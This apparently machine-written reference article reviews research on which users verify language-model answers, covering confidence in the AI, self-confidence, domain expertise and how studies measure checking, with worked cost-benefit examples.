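# Which users verify what a language model tells them

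## What verifying means and how studies link it to user traits

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let people converse with such a model, and people use them to find facts, draft documents, write code and ask about their health. Some of the chatbots' answers are false but read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. Users therefore have to decide, case by case or by habit, whether to check an answer before acting on it.

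People differ widely in how often they verify what a language model tells them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 38% of participants said they always verify what they get, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) observed 22 people working through four health questions with a search engine and a chatbot side by side. Some used a verification tactic on every question, while five never used one.

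Six traits might explain why some users check what a language model tells them and others don't: how capable they think the AI is, how capable they think they are, what they know about the subject, what they know about AI, how much they enjoy hard thinking, and how long they have used these tools. To test any of these, a researcher first has to decide what counts as checking, and studies often measure something other than checking.

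### Checking, disagreeing and catching errors

Verification, or checking, is any step a user takes to find out whether an answer is right before using it. This includes looking the answer up, opening its sources, testing it, and comparing it with what the user already knows.

Suppose a chatbot tells Maria that the town recycling centre closes at six on Sundays, when it actually closes at four. If she looks up the hours on the town's website, she has verified the answer, whether she finds the right hours and catches the error or lands on last year's page, which still lists six o'clock. Her neighbour Tom gets the same answer and ignores it because he never believes chatbots. He has rejected a wrong answer without verifying it. If he had remembered finding the gate locked at half past four, that would have been a check from memory. Priya wonders whether a chatbot is a sensible place to ask about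 opening hours, rewords her question to include the town's name, and then accepts the reply. She has thought critically about the exchange without checking the answer. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) asked 319 knowledge workers to report on critical thinking, which is a broader concept than verification.

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Maria on last year's page overrelies even though she checked.

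Her case is plausible. One question in the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues was whether traction helps low back pain (it does not). After participants looked into it, the share with the right answer fell from 59% to 14%, while their average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Across all 88 sessions, using at least one verification tactic had a correlation of only 0.03 with ending on the right answer. This doesn't mean checking is useless, because people tended to use both tools together, and with them more verification tactics, on the questions they knew least about and were more likely to get wrong. The most common tactic, judging a source by where it came from, also took little effort. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers. Some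 of the participants who overrelied most had hesitated and checked by asking the same chatbot follow-up questions, but then adopted the error anyway.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes similar distinctions in its review of the field. It separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (trying to check the answer, successfully or not) and reliance (whether the answer affects what the user decides). Its table lists reliance as a focus of all 18 studies, verification of six and skepticism of two. Much of the evidence cited about checking is therefore about which answers users followed.

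### How studies measure checking

The easiest way to study verification is to ask users about it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use an AI system at least monthly, asking how often they take each of seven steps, including looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI gives and talking to someone with expertise. Of these adults, 94.7% said they verify some but not all of the time, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% said always. The samples and questions differ, but the gap is so wide that answering "always" on a questionnaire is poor evidence of how often someone checks.

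Chat logs avoid the faulty memory and self-flattery that can distort users' own accounts, but they don't show checks made outside the chat. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify the user's next message in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") counted as checking, disputing or correcting the answer as challenging, and moving on as accepting. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges in which they replied to a checkable claim. However, a user who confirmed the answer in another tab and carried on chatting would be counted as accepting it, while one who looked it up and returned with a correction would be counted as challenging it.

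*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record the pages people visited. Such a log can show that someone opened a new tab to check an answer, but not that they checked it from memory. In 22 of the 88 sessions that Mayerhofer and colleagues observed, people compared what they found with what they already knew. The researchers could see this only because they had asked participants to think aloud.

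Other studies record whether the user followed or rejected the answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, go through the usual versions:

- Agreement is whether the user's final answer matches the AI's. It includes people who would have given that answer anyway.
- Switch fraction is how often users who had first answered differently change to the AI's answer.
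- Weight of advice does the same for numbers. If a user guesses 100, the AI says 200 and the user settles on 150, the weight is 0.5.

These measures capture overreliance directly when researchers plant errors, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment. But none of them records whether the user checked anything, so a trait associated with less agreement may belong to people who, like Tom, look nothing up.

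### The six traits and how studies measure them

Confidence in the AI is how able a user thinks the AI is to do a particular task. Self-confidence is how able a user thinks they are to do that task without the AI. Researchers usually ask users to rate each. Both are states that can change within minutes, since a user who feels sure about a recipe may feel lost when they turn to a tax form. General trust in AI, a user's readiness to believe AI systems across tasks, is a more lasting attitude. Yazan and colleagues measured it with four statements that participants rated on a seven-point scale.

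Some studies measure kinds of confidence that differ from self-confidence as the term is used here. Warren and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the accuracy of chatbot answers, and 95.4% were at least somewhat confident. Other studies ask how sure people are of the answer they have just given, often after they have seen the AI's answer.

Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, is at the stable end. In *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) describe it as a stable personality trait. They cut the standard questionnaire from 18 statements to six, using three samples with 1,596 people in all. *Teachers' Educational Beliefs and Need for Cognition* gives as examples "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and, scored in reverse, "Thinking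 is not my idea of fun". For the Turkish version used in that study, answers on two occasions correlated 0.89, so people kept nearly the same rank.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the answer is about. Researchers can measure it with a test or infer it from someone's training or job. Ratings of how familiar the topic feels are easier to collect, but they don't measure expertise.

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and the gap between tested and self-rated knowledge causes the most trouble for this trait. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of the available instruments, lists several self-rating scales, including one with 12 statements on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. It finds limited alignment between self-ratings and objective tests in the studies that used both. The subtitle of *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026)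 also refers to this mismatch. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students' answers to six self-rating questions correlated −0.39 with their scores on five multiple-choice questions. That correlation and its p-value of about 0.21 imply a sample of roughly a dozen students, so the result is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but the lack of a positive one is consistent with the other findings. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), self-reports predicted neither how students managed their use of a language model in a science task nor how well they did. If a study measures AI literacy by self-rating, a link with checking may therefore reflect how much users think they know about AI rather than how much they do know.

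Length of use is how long a person has been using AI tools, not how often they use them. Someone who started using a chatbot in 2022 and opens it once a month scores high on length and low on frequency.

### When a check pays

It helps to have one scheme in which all six traits have a place. The following rule is a device of this reference for keeping the explanations apart. It is not a finding. Checking pays when

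p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error as the user perceives it, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the user misses it, and c the cost of checking.

Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that the opening hours are wrong. Checking the website takes two minutes and would catch an existing error 80% of the time (d = 0.8), and a wrong answer would waste 30 minutes on a trip. The expected saving from checking is 0.10 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes, more than the two minutes it takes, so she should check. An otherwise identical but more trusting user who puts the chance of error at 5% would save only 1.2 minutes on average and should not check. Both choices are sensible given what each user believes. Checking becomes worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds p = 2 / (0.8 × 30), or about 8.3%.

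| Trait | Term it could act on | How |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | p | Higher confidence in the AI on this task means a lower perceived chance of error |
| Self-confidence | d, c | A user who feels able to judge the answer expects a check to work and to take little effort |
| Domain expertise | p, d, c | Knowledge makes odd answers stand out, and makes errors easier and quicker to find |
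| AI literacy | p, d | Knowing where models fail moves p towards the true error rate, up or down, and helps in choosing a check that works |
| Need for cognition | c | Effort feels cheaper to people who enjoy it |
| Length of use | p, c | Past answers, good or bad, shift p; practice can make checking quicker |

General trust would act on p as well, but for every task at once.

The table omits L because it depends mostly on the task, but L can outweigh the other factors. If a mistake would waste three hours, even the trusting user with p = 5% checks, because checking takes 2 minutes and saves an expected 7.2. A study that gives everyone the same trivia questions for the same small payment holds L nearly constant, which makes traits look more important than they may be in daily life.

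Users describe verifying in roughly these terms. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* linked it to how much impact a wrong answer would have, how little they could judge from their own knowledge, and how illogical the answer seemed. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking, and one of their interviewees said they skipped sources when in a rush. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on earlier models of reliance as a decision, name three influences similar to those in the rule: how correct the user thinks the model is, how correct they think they are themselves, and the payoffs.

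However, the rule counts time as the only downside of checking, even though people in the traction question gave up right answers after looking into them. It also assumes that users weigh each answer. Participants in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) repeatedly described checking as a standing practice rather than a reaction to doubt, and someone with such a practice may check regardless of p.

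### Odds ratios, correlations and causes

Many of these studies report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if 50% of users check, the odds are 1. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a predictor rises by one unit, and a ratio of 1 means no change. If 50% of a group checks, a one-unit rise takes that to 67% when the odds ratio is 2 and to 33% when it is 0.5. If 90% already check, an odds ratio of 2 takes that only to about 95%. Ratios are also hard to compare when predictors use different units, such as points on a seven-point scale and years of use, so the trait with the larger ratio may not be the stronger predictor.

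A reported odds ratio can also be larger than the one calculated from the percentages given with it. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants reported relying on the AI for 67.5% of answers in the ordinary condition and 74.3% under one way of displaying the model's uncertainty. The reported odds ratio was 1.87, but the percentages alone give 1.39. This is probably because the statistical model compares odds for a given participant and question, which usually produces a ratio further from 1 than comparing averages does.

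An odds ratio between a trait and checking is only a correlation. If experts check more, expertise may be the cause, or experts may have jobs in which mistakes matter more. Causation can also run the other way, since a person who checks often will find errors and lose confidence in the AI. Experimenters can randomly assign warnings or source links to answers, but they can't assign a trait such as need for cognition. Most of the interventions that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed change something in the answer. They write that empirical work on lasting differences between users "remains limited", and they list prior experience, people's monitoring of their own thinking, and confidence in the AI and in one's own knowledge as factors that may matter.

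## Confidence in the AI against confidence in oneself

One explanation, which predates chatbots, is that users decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing their confidence in the AI against their confidence in themselves on that task. On this account, users who think the AI is capable and doubt their own ability accept the answer without checking it, while those with the opposite opinions test it, look it up or redo the task themselves.

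Suppose Priya asks a chatbot to draft a letter asking her landlord to return a deposit. Her confidence in the AI determines p, her estimate of the chance of an error. Her self-confidence matters too. If she has written such letters before, she can compare the draft with what she would have written, so she can spot a wrong deadline with little effort. She can also fix the errors she finds. The rule p × d × L > c doesn't account for this ability, because under the rule catching an error is enough to avoid the loss. A user who spots a bad paragraph but can't write a better one gains much less from checking.

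A person's confidence in the AI and confidence in themselves both change from task to task, so comparing the two can explain, as fixed traits can't, why the same person checks one answer and not the next.

But self-confidence could also reduce checking. Priya might only skim the draft because she is sure she would notice a mistake. Or she might write the letter herself, which leaves no AI answer to verify.

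### Plant operators and chess players

The idea comes from research on factory automation. In John D. Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three controllers that they could leave on automatic or operate by hand. They rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Neville Moray published a paper with the same title in 1994.

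A model that combined the two ratings with each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. The two ratings alone don't account for all of that variance, since the model also included the bias term and followed the operators over time.

Operators can use automation and still check it, for example by putting a controller on automatic and watching its readings. In his fourth experiment, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. This is an early result on something close to verification, but it concerns only operators' judgement of whether the automation can do the task.

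Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, found that people's beliefs about how well humans and AI perform a task affected whether they heeded advice. Once they heeded it, they used advice from humans and from AI in similar ways. The researchers therefore propose that a person first decides whether the advice should count, and then how far to move towards it. But these beliefs were about humans in general, and a user may think people are good at a task and still doubt their own ability.

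Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured people's confidence in an AI and in themselves separately in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. According to their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), 100 participants solved 30 chess puzzles with AI assistance after three practice puzzles, choosing their own move first each time. Their self-confidence, rather than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestion. Participants also tended to blame themselves for failures the AI caused, so they kept relying on an AI that performed badly.

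Every player chose a move before seeing the AI's suggestion, so the task included the easiest kind of check, comparing the two. The players still had to decide whose move to play, which makes this a result about disagreeing with the AI. Most chatbot users have no answer of their own when the reply arrives, and may have to rely more on their opinion of the AI.

### The survey of 319 knowledge workers

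The main evidence on language models comes from the survey by Hao-Ping Lee (not the Lee of the plant experiments) and colleagues. They used the online panel Prolific to recruit people who said they used generative AI at work at least once a week. After dropping 14 of 333 responses for low effort, they had 319 participants. Each described three times they had used such a tool for work, if possible once to create something, once to find information and once to get advice. This gave 936 usable examples.

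For each example, participants rated on a five-point scale their confidence in their ability to do the task without the AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also said whether they had done any critical thinking on the task, and answered yes for 555 examples, or 59%. At the end, they filled in questionnaires on their general trust in generative AI and their tendency to reflect on their work.

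The researchers analysed the yes/no answers with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" change with each predictor while the others stay fixed. Because each participant contributed several examples, the model gave each participant their own baseline. This model and six further models on effort had 98 predictors in total. If no predictor had a real effect, about five would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

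| Predictor | Coefficient | Corrected p | Odds ratio | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI (per point) | −0.69 | < 0.001 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Self-confidence (per point) | 0.26 | 0.026 | 1.30 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the output (per point) | 0.31 | 0.046 | 1.36 | 67% |
| Tendency to reflect (per standard deviation) | 0.52 | < 0.001 | 1.68 | 72% |
| General trust in generative AI (per standard deviation) | −0.01 | 0.967 | 0.99 | 60% |

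The last two columns are calculations from the coefficients. A participant with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. One more point of confidence in the AI multiplies those odds by e^−0.69, or about 0.50, which lowers them to 0.75, a chance of about 43%. The type of task, and the participant's age, gender and occupation, made no significant difference.

Critical thinking seems to depend on more than the gap between users' confidence in the AI and their confidence in themselves. Raising both by one point leaves the gap unchanged, but the two coefficients add up to −0.43, which lowers the chance of critical thinking from 60% to about 49%. It would take about 2.7 extra points of self-confidence to make up for one extra point of confidence in the AI. If confidence in evaluating the output also rises by a point, the chance recovers to 57%, so a user who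 is a little more confident about everything should think critically nearly as often as before. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a point on one scale need not mean the same as a point on another.

Of the three ratings, confidence in evaluating the output is the closest to checking, because it concerns whether the user could tell a good answer from a bad one. It can differ from self-confidence, since someone who can't write a program may still be able to run one and see whether it works. The evidence for it is the weakest of the three, with a p-value just under 0.05, and it did not predict participants' reported effort in any of the six further models. It may also do little to distinguish users, since nearly everyone in the survey by Warren and colleagues had at least some of this confidence.

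### What the survey found about trust

In this study, confidence in the AI on the task at hand predicted less critical thinking. General trust in AI had a coefficient of almost exactly zero, so the study is summarised too broadly when people say, as they often do, that it shows trust in AI predicts less critical thinking.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes Lee and colleagues' central finding as a link between "higher trust in GenAI capability" and less critical thinking effort, moderated by self-confidence. Moderation would mean that confidence in the AI affects self-confident users differently from others. Lee and colleagues report a separate effect for each kind of confidence and no interaction between them. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, describe the result more accurately. They distinguish the three kinds of confidence, note that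 general trust was not a significant predictor, and conclude that the effect of confidence depends on what the user is confident in.

The zero means that general trust adds nothing once confidence in the AI on the task is known. Trusting users may still think less critically than sceptical ones, because the model compares people who have the same confidence in the AI on a given task. Suppose Tom's general distrust leads him to rate his confidence in the AI at 2 on a task where most people say 4. The model attributes any extra critical thinking to the rating of 2, leaving nothing for general trust to explain. Lee and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

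General trust did predict how much effort participants thought the AI saved them. They rated how using it changed the effort of six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating work, on a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more). Each additional standard deviation of general trust predicted a rating 0.24 lower for evaluation and 0.12 to 0.17 lower for recall, application and analysis. Confidence in the AI predicted lower ratings for five of the six activities, and each additional point of confidence predicted a rating 0.23 lower for evaluation.

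These ratings don't measure checking. A user may report less effort because the AI made the same amount of thinking easier, or because they handed the thinking over to it. Lee and colleagues consider both possibilities, and found that participants sometimes confused less effort on the task with less effort on critical thinking. If evaluating an answer has become easier, c has fallen, and the rule predicts more checking.

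### What the workers wrote

The participants also explained their yes or no answers in their own words, and these explanations are a more direct measure of verification than the answers. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing the AI's answer with other sources, such as manuals, websites or colleagues. One nurse, for instance, compared a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 described checking the sources that the AI had cited.

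Eighty-three participants gave trust in the AI and reliance on it as a reason for not thinking critically. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and knew it could do that easily, so "critical thinking didn't feel relevant". Some participants also doubted their own ability. One was unsure they could write legal letters without help, and Lee and colleagues report that this kind of self-doubt led people to accept the AI's output by default. The balance between confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself predicts that people who trust the AI and doubt themselves will check least.

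But many of the reasons for checking or not checking had nothing to do with either kind of confidence. 116 participants wanted to avoid a bad outcome, including one preparing a pharmacist's training record who feared suspension if it contained a mistake. Another reason, given by 55, was that the task was too trivial to check. A lack of time stopped 44, including a sales representative with a daily quota, and 11 said that critical thinking wasn't part of their job. One of these, a writer of marketing campaigns, left verification to another part of the team. A survey of individuals would record such a person as not checking, even though a colleague checks all of their work.

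Others were willing but unable to check or improve an answer. Fifty-eight participants had trouble inspecting it, for reasons such as not knowing the subject, and another 72 had trouble improving it even after seeing what was wrong.

These counts cover only what people happened to mention, so the other 205 participants may also have looked things up. The counts also don't show which reason matters most. The researchers asked people who said they had thought critically why they did, and people who said they hadn't why not, and there were more yes answers than no answers.

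### From critical thinking to checking

Participants' "yes" answers covered more than verification, which limits what the survey can tell us about it. Besides checking facts, participants counted setting a goal before opening the tool, rewording a prompt and changing the tone of a draft. The researchers had encouraged this by showing them examples of critical thinking beforehand, including checking the tone of an email. Part of the −0.69 coefficient may therefore come from people editing less when they think the AI writes well. The coefficient for verification alone could be larger or smaller.

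A second problem is that the survey results may reflect differences between tasks more than differences between users. Each participant reported several tasks, and the model combines comparisons between people with comparisons between one person's tasks. If everyone thinks harder on tasks the AI does badly, confidence in the AI will have a strong negative coefficient even if no user checks more than any other. Among characteristics of the person rather than the task, only the tendency to reflect, which is related to need for cognition, predicted the answer.

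The sample also probably includes few people with very little confidence in the AI, because all participants used generative AI at work every week. Participants described only tasks for which they had used AI, so tasks that self-confident workers did without it are missing. About 72% of the participants were under 35.

The most serious difficulty is that participants rated their confidence after the task was over. Imagine two bookkeepers who both start out rating a chatbot at 4 out of 5 for questions about tax deadlines. One looks up the date it gives her, finds that it is wrong and lowers her rating to 2. The other uses the date without checking and still rates the chatbot at 4. In a later survey, the less confident bookkeeper would be the one who had checked, although both were equally confident when they decided whether to check. People who recall accepting an answer may also conclude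 that they must have trusted it. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish causation.

### Experiments that measure confidence before the answer

Asking people for their ratings before they see an answer avoids this problem. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) did this in two experiments, reported in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. The experiments nearly repeat the survey under controlled conditions, but they are not independent of it, since Rintel and Tankelevitch worked on both.

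In the first experiment, 200 US adults planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each one, they rated their confidence in planning it themselves and their confidence in the AI. They could then ask for AI advice, which the researchers had generated in advance, and did so for 81% of events. One standard deviation more confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5, and the same rise in self-confidence divided them by about 5. The two effects were therefore nearly equal in size, as expected if people simply weigh their confidence in the AI against their confidence in themselves. People who were more confident in the AI also kept closer to its text, while self-confident people departed from it more.

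The researchers had deleted one important step from each piece of advice to see whether participants would notice. About 30% of the plans that people made without advice included that step, compared with 15% of the plans made with advice. Neither kind of confidence predicted whether a plan included the step, but so few plans did that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The second experiment had 300 participants and three deleted steps per event. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants advice on two of the four events, whether they wanted it or not. Plans made without advice contained 25% of the deleted steps, and plans made with it contained 18%. Self-confidence made a difference this time, as participants who were one standard deviation more confident in themselves included about five percentage points more of the deleted steps. Confidence in the AI again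 made no difference.

Colombatto and colleagues call this measure response verification, but it records whether people filled a gap, not whether they checked anything. The link with self-confidence also did not appear stronger among people who received advice than among those who received none, who had nothing to verify. The simplest explanation is that confident planners were better planners and would have thought of the missing steps anyway. That would help them catch an AI's omissions without making them check more.

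The experiments therefore support part of the survey's account. Confidence in the AI predicted whether people asked for its advice and how closely they followed it, but not whether they compensated for what the advice left out. That compensation was the closest these experiments came to measuring whether people caught errors.

They also show that it matters when people are asked about their confidence. Participants rated their confidence again after each event. In the second experiment, which randomly assigned who received advice, those who received it ended up more confident in the AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The more closely people's plans followed the advice, the more confident in the AI they were afterwards. In a survey that asks only afterwards, people who copied an answer would therefore tend to report high confidence in the AI even if that confidence had played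 no part in their decision to copy it. The increase did not carry over to a later event, but the survey asked about the task each person had just described, which is where the increase occurs.

### When the AI sounds sure

The explanation treats the two judgements as separate, but a chatbot can influence both. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which users' self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. Telling participants immediately whether their decisions were correct weakened the effect. If a confident-sounding answer raises a user's confidence in the AI and in themselves by a point each, the survey's coefficients predict that a 60% chance of critical thinking would fall to 49%.

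Some users treat the AI's stated confidence as a reason to check less. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users before their survey. One said he could use a confidence indicator to judge "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. In the survey, people relied mainly on outside information and sources when they verified answers, not on the AI's confidence. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence indicators had a small effect on how participants saw the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

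An AI's stated confidence has a clearer effect on what people accept. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 participants solved logic puzzles with an AI that displayed confidence scores. They were more likely to accept its recommendation when the score was high, even if the recommendation was wrong. When the scores matched how often the AI was right, participants' accuracy improved by 20%, compared with 2% when they didn't. Relying on a confidence score is a sensible way to save effort if the score is accurate. However, the experiment did not record whether participants checked the recommendations.

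### Confidence and checking side by side

The 2026 experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* measured both kinds of confidence and recorded whether participants checked the AI's answers. Its 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong on half of them. They could open links in the AI's answer or search the web, and the software logged both. On average, they rated their confidence in their own answer at 4.21 out of 5 and in the AI's answer at 3.41. In the condition that didn't display the AI's uncertainty, participants opened a link on about 56% of questions and searched the web on about 34%.

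People who trusted themselves more than the AI did a good deal of checking, as the balance between the two kinds of confidence would seem to predict. But participants rated their own answer after reading the AI's and doing any checking, so they may have been confident because they had just looked the answer up. Few people with no medical training would give themselves 4 out of 5 for answering a difficult medical question without the AI. The researchers had not planned to compare the two ratings, and they did not test whether either predicted checking.

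One group in the experiment saw a separate uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning. They opened links on 32% of questions and searched on 25%, both less often than the ordinary group, and they were less confident in their own answers (3.96 against 4.25). Lower self-confidence may have led them to check less, or they may have felt less sure because they had checked less.

The results for confidence in the AI are inconclusive because two analyses in the paper found opposite effects. In the main analysis, confidence was slightly lower with the step-by-step scores than without them (3.44 against 3.58, not a significant difference), while in the exploratory analysis it was higher with the scores (3.52 against 3.24).

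Participants' confidence in their own answers was also a poor guide to whether checking had worked. Their average confidence rating was 4.21, but they were right only 62% to 66% of the time, depending on the condition. One participant reported verifying carefully through web searches and feeling very confident in the final answers, but got half of them right, no better than guessing on yes/no questions.

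## Domain expertise

A nurse who ran the same searches as the lay participants in that medical experiment might have recognised a poor source and ignored it. Knowledge of this kind may also make people more willing to search, because they notice when part of an answer looks odd, know where to look it up and understand what they find. People without it may see no point in checking, or may be unable to, like some of the 58 knowledge workers in Lee and colleagues' survey who had trouble inspecting the AI's output.

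There is also a case for the opposite prediction, that people who know least will look things up most. A pharmacist who reads a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen already knows whether the dose is right, so she has no reason to open a reference book, but her customer can't tell without looking it up or asking someone. Some evidence fits this prediction. The people Mayerhofer and colleagues observed used more verification tactics on the questions they knew least about, and the lay participants in the medical experiment often opened links. People clearly do look things up when they know little about a subject, although neither study compared experts with novices.

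The pharmacist did verify the answer, because she compared it with what she knew. Both predictions can therefore be right if experts check more answers from memory and novices look more answers up.

### An expert and a novice with the same answer

Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth, a tax adviser, and Daniel, who has just gone freelance, that a self-employed person can deduct the full price of a new laptop this year. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the answer is wrong, and either of them would spend 120 minutes correcting a tax return if it were.

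Ruth first compares the answer with what she knows, which takes half a minute and would catch 70% of errors. Out of 100 such answers, 90 are right, seven are wrong and she notices, and three are wrong and she misses them. If she notices nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls from 10% to 3 in 93, or about 3.2%. Looking up the rule as well would take her four minutes.

Daniel can't judge the answer from memory. He would need ten minutes to find the rule on the tax authority's website and work out whether it applies to him, and he would catch an error only half the time. If the chatbot gives him a link to the right page, the check takes four minutes.

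| Check | d | c (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, from memory | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Ruth, looking up the rule afterwards | 0.9 | 4 | 3.5 | No |
| Daniel, finding the rule himself | 0.5 | 10 | 6.0 | No |
| Daniel, following a link to the rule | 0.5 | 4 | 6.0 | Yes |

Without the link, only Ruth, the expert, checks, because her expertise has raised d and lowered c. A browser log wouldn't record her checks, since she never leaves the chat. With the link, the log would show checks by Daniel but none by Ruth. Yet Ruth catches more errors, with three wrong answers in every 100 getting past her and five getting past Daniel.

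If the stakes were higher, Ruth and Daniel would no longer differ in the log. If a mistake set them back eight hours, looking up the rule would save Ruth an expected 14 minutes and Daniel 24, even without a link, so both would look it up. Studies of trivial and important questions could therefore reach different conclusions about expertise without either being wrong.

The example gives both people the same p, but in practice p may differ between them. Experts may have seen a chatbot make mistakes in their own field. They also tend to ask harder questions (a tax adviser would seldom need to ask about a laptop), and the chatbot is more likely to get those wrong.

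### What users say about missing knowledge

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Adrian Ryser, Florian Allwein and Tim Schlippe conclude that when users didn't verify what a language model told them, the cause in most cases appeared to be a lack of expertise and domain knowledge. They surveyed 192 people online, using mostly open questions. Nearly all the participants lived in Germany or Switzerland.

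Their evidence for this is thin. Only 3% of participants, about six people, gave a reason for not verifying. The researchers quote two of them, and both talked about ChatGPT, not the subject of their questions. One had thought ChatGPT was reputable, and the other trusted that its information came from valid Google sources. These answers suggest high confidence in the AI or a poor understanding of how it works, and an expert in the subject, such as a tax adviser, could have given either one.

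The participant mentioned earlier described the opposite pattern, verifying more when they were less able to judge an answer from their own knowledge. They said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in areas they knew nothing about, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. Because the questions they distrusted it on were both unfamiliar and important, it is hard to say which of the two led them to check.

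Some participants verified an answer only if it seemed wrong, unclear or strange. This habit should make experts check more, since an answer can seem wrong only to someone with some idea of the right one. It works badly for novices reading fluent answers. Among participants who had come across hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by their poor content, but participants couldn't report hallucinations they hadn't noticed.

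Ryser and colleagues didn't measure participants' domain knowledge. Their survey shows that users have reasons for both patterns, but it can't show which is more common.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Experts can check an answer more easily than novices, but they may not do it. In their 2010 review of research on older kinds of automation, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts and novices both monitor machines too little, and that simple practice doesn't cure this complacency. It happens mostly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An experienced pilot, for example, knows how to read the instruments but may be busy with something else. In terms of the rule, having other work to do raises c for everyone.

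A later experiment with radiologists found a large effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
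|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. All the readers could have checked every suggestion against the image in front of them. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the experienced readers looked harder at the image or saw more in it.

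*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a similar but more general pattern, in which junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. People also defer more when an output is harder to confirm independently, as the rule predicts when c rises.

Unlike the simulated mammogram system, a language model can argue for its answer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians made diagnoses with help from an AI model. Some of the explanations came from a language model. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), these explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right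 and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who had some clinical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did.

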